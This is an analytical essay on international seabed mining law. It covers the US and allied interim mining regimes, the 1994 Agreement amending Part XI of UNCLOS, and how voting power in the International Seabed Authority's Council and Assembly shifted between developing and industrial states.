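The United States had prepared an alternative before Reagan took office. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 allowed the government to license American companies to explore the deep seabed and, from 1988, to mine it. Congress presented the law as an interim measure until a treaty came into force. The Act disclaimed any American sovereignty over the seabed. Beesley reminded the Berkeley audience that it also recorded the American vote for the common heritage principle in 1970. West Germany passed a similar law in 1980, Britain and France in 1981, the Soviet Union and Japan in 1982, and Italy in 1985.

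These laws relied on the view that the freedom of the high seas lets a state regulate its own citizens anywhere on the ocean, including on the seabed, but not foreigners. An American licence therefore kept other American companies off a site but did not stop a French company from mining there. To keep foreign companies off as well, governments had to promise to respect each other's licences.

They made these promises in stages. On 11 June 1982 Kronmiller, a State Department official, reported to Malone on meetings with the French, British and Germans (Kronmiller 1982, in *Reciprocating States and the Law of the Sea*). On 2 September the four governments signed an interim agreement to help companies settle overlapping claims and to consult before issuing licences. In 1984 they joined Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands in the Provisional Understanding Regarding Deep Seabed Matters, in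 which each government agreed not to license a site that another had already licensed. The United States granted exploration licences to four consortia.

Malone (1983), in *The United States and the Law of the Sea After UNCLOS III*, presented this as a better system that would provide access to minerals without what he considered unnecessary political and economic restraints. He reported that American officials were processing applications for ten of the twelve sites that existing consortia wanted, and that five of the six consortia had agreed on how to resolve conflicts. He predicted that nobody would invest under the Convention without heavy government subsidy.

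He also attacked common ownership. The nodules were worth nothing until someone raised them, he argued, so it was false to assume that every nation had a property interest in the results. Companies do create most of the value, which is a good reason to let them keep most of the proceeds. It is a weaker reason to give them exclusive sites, because other states must then stay away from those sites and give up a freedom they would otherwise have.

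Ratiner differed from Malone over going without a treaty. He had told the Berkeley meeting that a comprehensive treaty was far better than an ocean policy that the United States made alone, and that he hoped the country would not have to resort to one. He also expected the Western allies to stay out of the treaty if the United States did, but the votes of France and Japan soon made that doubtful. Malone had stressed the administration's commitment to a treaty at the same meeting, but a year later he was arguing that the country could do without one.

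### What a miner could not get from Washington

The mutual-recognition agreements bound only the governments that made them. A company with an American licence had no protection against a Soviet or Indian expedition to the same site. Most governments denied that the licence gave the company any right to the nodules, so it could not be sure that their courts would recognise its ownership of a cargo of metal. *The Provisional Understanding Regarding Deep Seabed Matters*, an article in Cornell's international law journal, called the arrangement an ill-conceived regime for American mining.

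De Soto doubted that any bank "in its right mind" would finance a mine outside the Convention. McCloskey, whose district included the aerospace company Lockheed, a leading prospective miner, said a mining ship would move at about one knot, so protesters on sailboats or even surfboards could block it. He thought no company could get much of a guarantee against such blockades without a treaty.

Secure title was therefore the majority's main bargaining asset. Developing countries had no ships or processing plants to offer, but their governments could agree to recognise a miner's claim to a site and reject anyone else's. Only a treaty with very wide membership could gather enough of these promises to make a title valid almost everywhere.

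The majority used this asset in the resolution on pioneer investors. A company or state that had spent $30 million on seabed activities by the start of 1983 (1985 for developing countries) could reserve up to 150,000 square kilometres for exploration, an area larger than Greece. In return it had to find a sponsoring government that had signed the Convention, offer a second area for the Authority's use, and give back at least half of its own area within eight years. It could not begin commercial mining until the Convention entered into force. De Soto suggested that American companies might move to the flags of states that joined, and said this would merely be market forces at work.

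The asset was worth less if the industrial states stayed out. The Convention would have protected a registered site from Peru, which had no means of mining it, but not from a company with an American licence. Ratiner also noted that a production ceiling could not work while major producers remained outside the treaty. Each side could therefore give a miner only part of the title it needed.

Experience in the 1980s did not show how much the lack of full title mattered. No company mined commercially under a national law, but low metal prices would have prevented mining even with full title. Reagan had acknowledged in July 1982 that demand did not yet justify mining.

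### American opposition after 1994

Oxman concluded that the 1994 Agreement substantially accommodated Reagan's stated objections. It guaranteed the United States a Council seat if it joined, removed the production ceiling and compulsory technology transfer, and barred amendments to the mining rules without American consent. Several American conservatives still reject the Convention.

Some of them argue that Reagan would have done the same. *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* (Groves 2007) misreads his statement of January 1982 as announcing an intention to reject the treaty. In that statement, Reagan promised to support ratification if the conference met his conditions. The Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years* has better evidence, a diary entry of 29 June 1982 in which Reagan wrote that he "will not sign 'Law of the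 Sea' treaty even without seabed mining provisions." Ten days later he publicly confined his objections to those provisions. If the diary records his settled view, by then no concession on the seabed would have secured his signature.

The sceptics object to the institution more than to particular clauses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* calls the changes of the 1990s slight and criticises the Convention for still creating an international tribunal and a new bureaucracy. Doug Bandow, who had been Reagan's deputy representative at the conference, wrote in a letter of July 1982, now in the Reagan Library, that the treaty institutionalised the redistribution of income under third-world control. Changing the voting rules cannot satisfy someone who objects to any international body having authority over mining.

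Sceptics add that the United States already has what it wants from the rest of the Convention. Malone argued in 1983 that navigation rights came from customary law, which arises from states' practice and binds them whether or not they sign a treaty. The Heritage Foundation notes that no other country has challenged the 200-mile economic zone that Reagan proclaimed that year.

This argument is persuasive for navigation and coastal zones, where most states behave alike. It does not apply to a mine site in the Area, because a customary right needs general acceptance and the parties to the Convention have promised not to recognise claims made outside it. Supporters of ratification also point out that a country must join the Authority to vote in it. The web page *1994 Agreement gave U.S. Permanent seat in Council of international seabed authority* describes each chamber of the Council as having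 a veto and traces the idea to a 1970 proposal by the Nixon administration. The United States could not normally use that veto alone, because it would need the support of two other members of its four-state chamber.

In *Opportunity On the Oceans*, John Norton Moore and Lawrence Eagleburger, a former Republican secretary of state, also raise the risk to the United States' reputation. They warn that allies and adversaries would see a failure to ratify the Convention as the work of an ideological extreme. Military commanders and the US Chamber of Commerce testified in favour of ratification in 2012. That July, 34 senators pledged to vote against the Convention, just enough to defeat it if all 100 voted. The United States had still not ratified it in 2026.

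## The case for the 1994 compromise, and its critics

During the 1980s developing countries ratified the Convention while the industrial states held back. Most industrial states had signed it, and their delegates sat on a Preparatory Commission that drafted rules for the future Authority. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) says that the Preparatory Commission could settle technical points but could not correct the "deficiencies and flaws" of Part XI. Correcting them required a separate negotiation, in which developing countries would have to renegotiate terms they had already won.

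### The consultations of 1990 to 1994

Governments in both camps had said they were willing to talk. Britain said in 1984 that it hoped for further negotiations. Chile called for changes to Part XI in 1986, and in 1987 the Group of 77 offered a dialogue to any interested country, whether or not it had signed the Convention, as Chile's delegate recalled at the UN in 1994 (*General Assembly Official Records, Forty-eighth Session, 101st Meeting*).

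In July 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, invited a limited number of interested governments to informal consultations. Satya Nandan of Fiji, then the UN official in charge of ocean affairs, helped organise and chair them. The participants began with the reasons industrial states had not ratified the convention. The European Commission lists eight: costs to members, the Enterprise, decision-making, the review conference, technology transfer, production limits, the compensation fund and the financial terms of contracts. Because the talks started from these objections, they could only move Part XI towards the industrial states' position.

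Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who succeeded Pérez de Cuéllar in 1992, opened the consultations to every UN member. There were fifteen rounds in all, and between 75 and 90 states attended the later ones. An article printed after Oxman's in the same journal lists nine issues rather than eight. The participants agreed on fairly detailed solutions to six of them, but only on general principles for the other three, to be applied once mining came near.

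Much had changed since 1982. In the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly Official Records, Forty-eighth Session, 100th Meeting* (1994), Japan's delegate blamed a stagnant metals market for the delay in mining and cited experts who did not expect commercial operations before 2010. The Soviet bloc had broken up, and many governments were moving from state direction of the economy towards markets. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), the resolution that adopted the Agreement, gives "a growing reliance on market principles" as a reason to re-evaluate the seabed rules.

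The talks became urgent when Guyana deposited the sixtieth ratification on 16 November 1993, which meant that the Convention would enter into force twelve months later. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified it, all of them developing countries except Iceland, Malta and the former Yugoslavia. These states were about to become members of an Authority, with no mining expected for at least fifteen years. The 1982 text also obliged members to provide half the cost of the Enterprise's first mine in interest-free loans.

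The Authority's running costs alone would have been a problem. Members were to share them on a scale based on the UN's scale for its own budget. If the states that joined normally paid, say, a tenth of the UN budget between them, each would have had to pay a share of the Authority's costs about ten times its share of the UN budget. The European Commission thought that developing countries accepted the need for changes only because of these burdens and the political and economic shifts of recent years. The Commission represented governments on the other side of the negotiations, but several delegates from developing countries gave similar reasons.

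Industrial states had their own reason to hurry, because the Authority's first members would set its procedures and precedents, and the states with mining companies would be absent. An informal group of developed and developing countries drafted the "boat paper", and Italy's delegate said the final Agreement derives from it. The talks ended quickly, with a draft agreement dated 26 May 1994, a revision dated 3 June and the Secretary-General's final report dated 9 June (International Seabed Authority, 2022). Australia's delegate conceded that an "immovable deadline" had left some participants less than satisfied.

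### A treaty that overrides a treaty

The negotiators could not use the Convention's own procedure to amend Part XI, because that procedure goes through the Council and the Assembly, which would not exist until November. More than sixty states had also ratified the text as it stood. After considering four legal forms, the negotiators chose a second treaty and described it as an agreement on "implementation". Brazil's delegate told the UN General Assembly that the word was chosen deliberately, since a formal amendment would have caused legal and conceptual problems for states that had already ratified.

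The Agreement leaves the Convention's text unchanged. Article 2 requires states to read the Agreement and Part XI together as a single instrument, and the Agreement prevails wherever the two are inconsistent (Centre for International Law, *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994). An annex lists the provisions of Part XI that "shall not apply". Britain's delegate said that the new rules supersede the old ones.

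States could come under the Agreement in several ways:

- A state that ratifies the Convention after 28 July 1994 accepts the Agreement with it. No state can accept the Agreement without the Convention.
- A state that had ratified earlier could sign the Agreement under a simplified procedure. Its silence then counted as consent, and the Agreement bound it twelve months after adoption unless it objected in writing first.
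- From 16 November 1994, states that had voted for the text or signed it applied it provisionally, within the limits of their national laws, unless they opted out.

The simplified procedure still required a signature, so a state that had ratified the Convention early and then did nothing stayed outside the Agreement. This is why the Authority had 17 more members than the Agreement had parties in March 2026.

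The Agreement needed the consent of 40 states to enter into force, including at least seven from the list of states with pioneer investments in the seabed. At least five of those seven had to be developed countries. The European Commission described this condition as the developing countries' assurance that their concessions would bring industrial states into the Convention. If too few pioneer states had consented by 16 November 1998, provisional application would have ended and the original Part XI would have applied again.

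Iran's delegate thought the assurance too weak, because five developed states could bring the Agreement into force while other major industrial countries stayed out, as the United States has since done. But a stricter condition would have let a single reluctant government stop the Agreement from entering into force for everyone else.

Some governments still faced a ratification debate even though the treaty was called an implementation. Mexico's delegate said that the Senate had approved the Convention and would have to approve the changes, so Mexico would not apply them provisionally. Cuba also needed a new constitutional process. Mexico was also worried about the precedent. Its delegate said that a "fundamental change" in the circumstances of seabed mining justified the Agreement, but insisted that this gave nobody a right to revise other parts of the Convention.

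### The vote of 28 July 1994

The General Assembly adopted the Agreement by 121 votes to none. Colombia, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Russia, Thailand and Venezuela abstained, and 56 of the 184 members did not vote, according to the Assembly's voting record. The United States, which had voted against the Convention in 1982, voted in favour.

Indonesia's delegate, Hasjim Djalal, announced that the Group of 77 endorsed the text. China and Cameroon, whose delegates had argued against vetoes in the earlier negotiations, co-sponsored it. The Chinese delegate praised the end of production quotas and said the Agreement safeguarded the common heritage principle.

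Russia's objections resembled the Soviet Union's. Its delegate complained that the Agreement treated pioneer investors unequally, set no firm limit on the Authority's spending, and could be read as letting some states control what others did on the seabed. Russia argued that all states had an equal right to use the minerals. Djalal asked for the floor to reject this on behalf of the Group, which still held that nobody could mine outside the Convention and the Agreement.

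### What changed besides voting and the Enterprise

Beyond the Council's voting rules and the Enterprise, the Agreement rewrote much of the mining system.

| Subject | 1982 text | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A ceiling on nickel, with a separate authorisation for each producer | No ceiling and no authorisations; "sound commercial principles" and international trade rules |
| Revising the system | A review conference at which three quarters of the parties could bind the rest | No such conference; a review at any time on the Council's recommendation, and amendments by the ordinary procedure |
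| Fees | $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year | $250,000 to apply for exploration or exploitation, and no annual fee before commercial production |
| Aid to exporters hurt by seabed mining | Compensation that could draw on members' contributions | Assistance without any duty on members to contribute |
| Institutions | A full set of organs from the start | Organs added as mining develops |

The trade rules came from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization. They bar governments from subsidising seabed mining beyond what that treaty allows, and from favouring seabed minerals over minerals from land, or the reverse. They gave exporters some protection in place of the production ceiling, and Chile's delegate said that states must uphold the ban on subsidies.

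The 1994 Agreement protects land-based producers more narrowly than the 1982 text did. Its ban on subsidies stops governments from making seabed metal artificially cheap, but exporters in the 1970s had feared that rich, plentiful nodules would make the metal cheap even without subsidies. Cuba's delegate told the UN General Assembly that his country mined the same minerals on land and had lost safeguards that the 1982 text gave it, though Cuba still voted for the Agreement.

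The compromise protected American companies' access to the system. A consortium that had already explored under American law would count as technically and financially qualified if its government certified that it had spent $30 million, at least a tenth of it on the site in question. Its contract terms had to be at least as good as those of the pioneers who had registered with the Preparatory Commission. Russia considered this provision, among others, unfair.

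The text also set a deadline for regulations. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can request the necessary rules, and the Council must complete them within two years. If the Council misses the deadline while an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan of work. Oxman read this as requiring approval, while the European Commission summarised it as a duty to consider the plan and approve it if appropriate. A delay in the Council therefore helps the applicant on Oxman's reading, but may leave the applicant waiting on the Commission's.

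Members limited costs by keeping the Authority small at first. The Legal and Technical Commission took over the work of the Economic Planning Commission until mining approached, and the United Nations paid the Authority's administrative bills until the end of the year after the Agreement entered into force. A new Finance Committee, with guaranteed seats for the largest contributors, had to make its financial recommendations by consensus. Britain did not want a large Authority while so little was happening on the seabed. Jamaica, the Authority's host, supported saving money but warned that excessive cuts would paralyse the common heritage.

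### The defence: a common heritage needs the states that can mine

Kenneth Rattray of Jamaica made the defenders' central argument to the UN General Assembly when he said that a convention meant for mankind as a whole had to secure the participation of mankind as a whole. Austria's delegate called a Convention without the major industrial countries a "mere torso". The states bound by such a Convention could not have mined the seabed themselves, so they would have earned no mining revenue to share under its rules.

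Kenya's delegate acknowledged that his government had found it hard to reopen a balance it had already ratified. But he argued that the balance was eroding anyway, because fewer than a third of states had ratified the Convention, and only one of those was a developed industrial country. On this view, developing countries gave up entitlements that existed mainly on paper and gained the wider membership needed to put the remaining ones into practice.

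Defenders add that industrial states made concessions too. By joining, those with their own seabed mining laws would accept that no state may claim any part of the Area and that their companies need a contract with the Authority. The Agreement's preamble reaffirms that the Area's resources are the common heritage of mankind, and no later amendment may abandon that principle. The delegate of Malta, which had proposed the principle, expressed "extreme satisfaction" that it had survived.

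The compromise also had benefits beyond mining. The Convention governs fishing zones, navigation, pollution and disputes at sea, and Hans Corell, the UN's legal counsel, warned that the industrial states' absence weakened all of it. This argument is weaker for the 200-mile economic zone, a developing-country initiative that, as Namibia's delegate observed, had already become customary law. Coastal states in Africa and Latin America therefore did not have to make concessions on the seabed to secure their zones. Wider membership could still bind more states to the Convention's obligations, including its procedures for settling disputes.

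Delegates in New York stressed how much of the common heritage remained. Oxman was addressing Americans, so he emphasized how many of its original instruments had gone. To show that the Agreement met Reagan's objections, he pointed out that it curtailed the Authority's discretion and "sharply confined" the Enterprise. Both accounts are accurate, and critics of the Agreement can take most of their evidence from Oxman's.

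### The criticism: the name without the redistribution

Like the Indian jurist R. P. Anand, Stephan Hobe, a professor at the University of Cologne, thought the common heritage principle had lost force. Hobe (1998) identified five core elements in the concept, which he described as once fashionable as a way to bring solidarity into international law. He saw a tendency to soften it in the Agreement and in a 1996 UN declaration on the benefits of space exploration.

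Critics argue that a principle of this kind does little without instruments to carry it out. The 1982 text had several that would have moved money, technology or power towards poorer countries: loans for the Enterprise, compulsory licences, a production ceiling backed by compensation, and a review that three quarters of the parties could decide. The Agreement removed or weakened them all. It kept article 140's open-ended promise of equitable sharing and a ban on national claims, but the ban redistributes nothing by itself.

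Iran's delegate made much of this argument on the day of the vote, though Iran voted in favour. He called an independent Enterprise the main way to put the common heritage into effect, and doubted that it could ever compete without the funding and reserved production it had lost. He also objected to how long contractors could now explore. An exploration contract lasts fifteen years and can be extended by up to five years at a time if economic conditions do not justify mining, so the benefits might remain uncertain for decades.

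Defenders can reply that unprofitable mines would have produced no benefits under any contract terms, and that the 1982 text could not change the price of nickel. But low metal prices justify less of the Agreement than its defenders claim. They explain why the Authority did not need a large staff in 1994, and perhaps why nobody should have lent money to the Enterprise that year, but not why a large majority of members should lose the power to revise the mining system a generation later. Because the problem was temporary, the Agreement could have used a temporary measure, for example suspending the expensive provisions until mining became likely.

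Industrial governments would probably have refused to merely suspend the clauses, because they objected to more than the cost. The British government had told Parliament that production limits contradicted free-market principles and that compulsory technology transfer was unacceptable. The Reagan administration had opposed both as precedents. A suspended clause would still have been a precedent, and a bank asked to finance a forty-year mine would have had to consider what would happen when the suspension ended. The permanent changes are therefore best understood as concessions made to secure these governments' participation, rather than as a response to the metals market.

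The Agreement's title drew criticism too. Algeria's delegate referred to the "so-called implementation" of Part XI and said the Agreement often changed its substance. Poland, which was losing a guaranteed Council seat for its region, agreed that the Agreement modified some provisions very seriously. To limit the effect of these changes, Algeria argued that states must interpret the Agreement in the spirit of the Convention because the two texts form a single instrument. That argument helps where the Agreement is ambiguous, but not where it disapplies an article outright, as it does for most of the production policy.

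### Whether the consent was free

Some critics go further and say developing countries agreed under threat. The national mining laws and the 1984 mutual-recognition agreement had given industrial states the beginnings of a rival regime, and governments were worried about it. Argentina said it would apply the Agreement provisionally to avoid the risks of two regimes. The Czech Republic, a sponsor of a pioneer investor, warned that incompatible rules could lead to conflict.

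Statements in the debate support the charge that developing countries accepted the Agreement under pressure. Algeria said it accepted the draft out of "realism", because it was the only possible basis for bringing in the largest maritime powers. Cuba said that this was not the time to weigh advantages and disadvantages. Ecuador, which had never signed the Convention and refused to join in adopting the Agreement, credited developing countries with accepting requirements "imposed by the evolution of the international situation".

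The threat of rival mining was distant in 1994, since mining was no more profitable under American law than under the Convention. Developing countries were under more immediate pressure from their own success in bringing the Convention into force, which would leave them paying for the Authority with few others to share the cost. They could have refused the Agreement and kept their majority, but they would then have run an Authority without most of the states that had mining companies. Not every developing country consented reluctantly. India, which had a registered site in the Indian Ocean and hoped for technological cooperation with developed countries, sponsored the resolution and called the outcome satisfactory to all nations.

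A stronger complaint is that the industrial states had to do little in return. Iran asked them to review their national mining laws and the licences they had issued under them, but the Agreement did not require them to repeal the laws or revoke the licences. The American law remained in force, and a company was relying on it in 2026. Sri Lanka's delegate said that developed countries now had to match the Group of 77's flexibility with a willingness to cooperate. Mexico voted for the Agreement but withheld its signature until there were clearer signs that the industrial states would ratify, because changing Part XI did not guarantee that they would.

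## How far voting power moved in 1994

The 1994 Agreement left developing countries with nearly the same number of votes in the Authority, but made it harder for them to win with those votes alone. Three members of a small group can now block Council decisions that would have taken ten or thirteen members to block under the 1982 text. On the most important subjects, a single state could already block the Council under the 1982 text, and it still can.

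### Seats on the Council

Both texts divide the Council into the same five groups with the same number of seats in each, and the Agreement changes only the qualifications for those seats. It measures consumption and imports in group A by value, adds island states to the special interests in group D, and drops a seat that the 1982 text reserved for Eastern Europe among the investors in group B. It also rewords the criteria for the two reserved seats in group A so that the United States and Russia can take them if they wish.

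The Assembly elects the Council but has little choice of candidates, because groups A to D each nominate only as many states as they have seats. Rüdiger Wolfrum's *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex* (1995) traces this rule to a dispute in the Preparatory Commission over whether the Assembly had to accept the groups' nominees. Without the rule, a majority in the Assembly could have filled the consumers' and investors' seats with whichever eligible states it preferred. The International Seabed Authority (2026) recorded its latest election, for 2027 to 2030, as "subject to the understandings reached in the regional and interest groups".

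One of these understandings, from 1996, divides the seats among regions. The International Seabed Authority's *Election to Fill Vacancies in the Council* (2026) gives the formula as ten for Africa, nine for Asia-Pacific, eight for Western Europe and others, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, and three for Eastern Europe. That makes 37, one more than the Council has, so the regions take turns giving up a seat. The region that gives one up may send a state that can speak but not vote. The Secretariat planned for Africa to give up a seat in 2027, followed by Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Western group. But the list of members drawn up after the election shows ten African states for 2027 and only two from Eastern Europe, as in 2026. States also share terms. The Netherlands won a group E seat for 2025 to 2028 and agreed to let Belgium hold it for one year and Norway for two.

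In 2026 developing states hold 24 of the 36 seats, or two thirds. Wolfrum had expected between 22 and 25. Neither treaty defines a developing state, so the count involves some judgement. It includes Singapore, which the Secretariat lists as eligible for group D, and leaves out South Korea, which Wolfrum still classed as developing in 1995.

### The Council's voting rules in 1982

Article 161, in Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), sorted the Council's substantive decisions by subject and required a different majority for each group. The numbers below are for votes in which all 36 members take part.

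| Majority required | Main subjects | Votes to pass | Votes to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | Directives to the Enterprise, recommendations on compensation for exporters, agreements with other organisations | 24 | 13 |
| Three quarters | The Authority's specific policies, control of contractors, the budget, emergency orders, nominations for Secretary-General | 27 | 10 |
| Consensus | Mining regulations, rules for sharing revenue, measures to protect exporters, amendments to Part XI | No objection | 1 |

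This Council never met, because the Agreement was already being applied provisionally when the Authority began work. But the 2026 membership gives an idea of how the rules would have worked. The 24 developing states could have won a two-thirds vote by themselves if they had all voted together. For a three-quarters vote they would have needed three of the twelve industrial states, so any ten of those twelve could have blocked it.

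Developing countries therefore never had full control of the Council, even on paper. They could have instructed the Enterprise or recommended compensation without any industrial state's support, but they would have needed some of that support to pass a budget, set a policy or discipline a contractor. A single objection would have defeated any mining regulations they proposed.

### Voting by chamber

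The Agreement, in the text reproduced by the Centre for International Law, replaces the lists of questions requiring two-thirds and three-quarters majorities with one rule. If the Council cannot reach consensus, it decides questions of substance by two thirds of the members present and voting, unless a majority in any chamber opposes the decision. Groups A, B and C are each a chamber, and the developing states in groups D and E together form a fourth.

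A majority of four is three. If three members of group B vote against a proposal and the other 33 members of the Council vote for it, the proposal fails.

The membership in the table comes from the International Seabed Authority's *The Council*.

| Chamber | Members in 2026 | Votes to block |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, consumers and importers | China, Italy, Japan, Russia | 3 of 4 |
| Group B, investors | France, Germany, India, South Korea | 3 of 4 |
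| Group C, exporters | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa | 3 of 4 |
| Developing states of groups D and E | Argentina, Bangladesh, Brazil, Cameroon, Costa Rica, Ghana, Indonesia, Jamaica, Lesotho, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Nauru, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Singapore, Tanzania, Tonga, Trinidad and Tobago, Uganda | 11 of 20 |
| None | Norway, Poland, Spain, United Kingdom | Only as part of 13 across the Council |

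Developing states asked for more than this. According to the U.S. president's October 1994 message sending the treaty to the Senate, they wanted the six members of group D to form their own chamber. Four states could then have blocked a decision. Industrial governments objected that developing countries already had enough seats to protect themselves, and the compromise was to add the developing members of group E to the chamber. The message gives an estimate of eleven states needed to block a decision, which is still correct.

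The fourth chamber adds little to developing states' power to block decisions. Any thirteen states can block a decision by denying it a two-thirds majority, and developing states need eleven votes to block one through their chamber. They are slightly worse off on subjects that used to require a three-quarters majority, where they needed only ten votes to block. Members of the small chambers now need only three votes, down from ten or thirteen depending on the subject.

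A minority scattered across the groups has also lost some of its power to block decisions. Suppose Italy, Japan, France, Germany, Australia, Canada, Norway, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom all oppose a new policy on contractors. Their ten votes would have blocked it under the 1982 text. Under the Agreement it passes by 26 to 10, because only two members of each small chamber oppose it. To block it, the ten would need South Korea, Russia or another member of one of those chambers to join them.

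### Who can use the small chambers

The chambers protect particular interests in metals, and industrial states do not control every chamber. In 2026, they have the three votes needed to block a decision only in group B, through France, Germany and South Korea, and in group A if Russia sides with Italy and Japan. In group C, Australia and Canada need the support of Chile or South Africa.

Italy has agreed to give up its seat in group A to the United States if the United States joins the Authority. The other members of that chamber would then be China, Japan and Russia. To block a decision, the United States would need the vote of at least one of its two main rivals, China and Russia.

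Wolfrum noted in 1995 that the consumers and investors would not necessarily be industrial states. The Secretariat's 2026 list of countries eligible for group A has 28 names, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Zambia. A state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one of them, so India votes as an investor although it also appears on the lists for consumers, exporters and special interests.

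Developing countries that export minerals could gain a veto through Group C. At least two of its four members must be developing states that depend on mineral exports. If a third such state took a seat held by Australia or Canada, the three could block an ordinary Council decision that favoured seabed mining. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, formerly Zaire, is eligible as an exporter but has no seat on the Council in 2026. Under the 1982 text, the same three states would have needed seven allies to block a decision that required a three-quarters majority, as most did, and ten to block one that required two thirds.

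### Absences and emergency orders

The thresholds fall when members are absent. Only 33 of the 36 Council members sent representatives in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. If all 33 had voted, 22 could have passed a decision and 12 could have blocked one.

Under the 1982 text, the winning side also had to include a majority of the whole Council, or 19 members. The Agreement disapplies the paragraphs that contained this requirement, and the new rule does not repeat it, although Wolfrum describes it as still in force. When only 19 members are present, the minimum for a quorum, 13 votes can now be enough.

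The Agreement made one kind of decision easier for the majority. Under article 161, the Council could order a contractor to suspend operations that threatened serious harm to the marine environment, but the order lapsed after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. A single government on the Council could therefore have let mining resume by objecting. The Agreement removed this limit along with the paragraph requiring a three-quarters majority, so an order can now last longer than 30 days if the ordinary majority supports it and no chamber opposes it.

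### Decisions that still need consensus

The new voting rule does not apply to decisions that the Convention reserves for consensus, which are still those on mining regulations, the rules for sharing revenue, measures to protect exporters, and amendments to Part XI. The Convention defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection. If the Council's president expects an objection, a conciliation committee of up to nine members has fourteen days to find an acceptable text. If the committee cannot find one, the proposal fails.

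Jamaica and Nauru can therefore block mining regulations as easily as Germany or China can. No power moved between states on these subjects in 1994, although they include the terms on which companies will mine and the rules for dividing the proceeds.

The consequences of a deadlock did change, because without the review conference a state that likes the existing treaty can block amendments indefinitely. Wolfrum argued that consensus now protects mining, because a failure to agree on regulations cannot by itself delay an application, while regulations already in place are hard to change. His second point is plainly right, but his first depends on the two-year deadline, whose meaning governments dispute.

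### Approving and rejecting a mine

Plans of work have a separate procedure. Under the 1982 text, as Engo had told the Berkeley meeting, one friendly government could prevent the Council from rejecting a plan that the Legal and Technical Commission had recommended. States making or sponsoring the application could not do this, because they took no part in the decision. Before the Council could consider rejection, an opponent also had to object in writing within fourteen days, allege a specific breach of the requirements and go through conciliation.

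Under the Agreement, the Council must approve a recommended plan unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If all 36 members vote, rejection requires 24 votes, including at least three from each of groups A, B and C and at least eleven from the developing states' chamber. If the Council reaches no decision within 60 days, or a longer period that it sets, the plan is approved automatically.

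Rejecting a plan requires a majority in each chamber, so a tie in any one chamber saves it. That takes two votes in a chamber of four, or ten in the developing states' chamber. Thirteen votes across the whole Council also save a plan. By contrast, blocking an ordinary decision takes three votes in a chamber of four.

The 1994 rule made it easier for the Council to reject a recommended plan, since one supporter used to be enough to prevent this. The difference is smaller when the sponsor sits in groups A, B or C, because the Agreement does not exclude sponsors from the vote. If Germany sponsored an application in 2026, it would need only one of France, India and South Korea to vote with it to block a rejection. All three belong to the investors' group themselves and may not want to set a precedent for rejecting plans.

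According to a briefing by the Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), an American organisation that campaigns for ocean conservation, two abstentions in a small chamber are enough to save a plan from rejection. But in ordinary UN practice, members who abstain do not count as "voting", so if two members of group B abstained and the other two voted to reject, the chamber would have voted for rejection. Abstentions do still help the applicant, because once two members have abstained, one vote for the plan produces a tie.

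Other changes in 1994 helped applicants more than the new rejection rule hurt them. The 1982 conference had not agreed on how the Legal and Technical Commission should vote, and draft rules proposed a two-thirds majority. The Agreement set a simple majority instead. The Commission has 41 members in 2026, so 21 experts can make a recommendation that the Council will struggle to overturn. A two-thirds majority would have required 28.

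Applicants also gained when the 1994 Agreement ended production authorisations. Wolfrum, citing the Uruguayan jurist Felipe Paolillo, notes that developing countries had accepted nearly automatic approval of plans only on condition that approval did not include permission to produce. The Agreement removed that condition but kept the near-automatic approval, so an approved plan for exploitation is now the Authority's permission to mine.

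The Council has more freedom over a plan if the Legal and Technical Commission recommends rejecting it or makes no recommendation. Approval then requires an ordinary decision, with two thirds in favour and no chamber opposed. The 1982 text required three quarters. Three members of a small chamber can block the plan, as can eleven members of the developing states' chamber.

This makes the recommendation valuable, and governments argued about it in 2023, when they expected an application before the mining regulations were ready. Germany and the Netherlands suggested telling the Legal and Technical Commission to report on such an application without recommending approval. China and Norway objected that this would compromise the experts' independence. Pew supported the suggestion and quoted a record of the 1992 consultations. According to the record, the special procedure was meant to guarantee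 access for applicants whom the experts had found "to be qualified under the rules and regulations of the Authority". If no such regulations exist, that reason for limiting the Council's discretion does not apply.

The record is good evidence of what the negotiators intended, but the voting clause they wrote has no exception for missing regulations. The Council only issued a reminder that the Legal and Technical Commission is not obliged to recommend either approval or rejection. Brazil, Canada, Chile and France were among those that supported limiting recommendations, while Australia, Japan, Mexico, Nauru and Singapore had doubts, so the disagreement did not follow the old division between rich and poor countries.

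### The Assembly and the Finance Committee

Developing countries still make up more than two thirds of the Assembly. The Secretariat's regional lists contain 171 states, of which 124 belong to the African, Asia-Pacific or Latin American groups. Without Japan, South Korea and Cyprus, the count is 121, which is above the two-thirds mark of 114. If they all attended, they could pass any substantive decision without an industrial state's vote. But only 85 states attended the July 2026 Assembly, slightly short of the majority of members that the Convention requires for a quorum.

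The Agreement narrowed what this majority can decide. Under the 1982 terms, the Assembly could set the Authority's general policies. It now does so "in collaboration with the Council". Its decisions on any subject that the Council also handles, and on any administrative, budgetary or financial matter, must be based on the Council's recommendations. If the Assembly disagrees with a recommendation, it can only return the matter to the Council with its views. A three-member minority in the Council can therefore prevent the Assembly from adopting a proposal on these matters by blocking the recommendation.

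The 1982 text already made the Assembly depend on the Council in some matters. It required a Council recommendation for revenue-sharing rules and had the Council submit the budget. The 1994 Agreement extended this dependence to almost every important matter. Wolfrum acknowledged that the Convention still calls the Assembly the supreme organ, but thought this no longer described its real relationship with the Council. In 2025 members still disagreed about the Assembly's role in setting a general policy for the marine environment.

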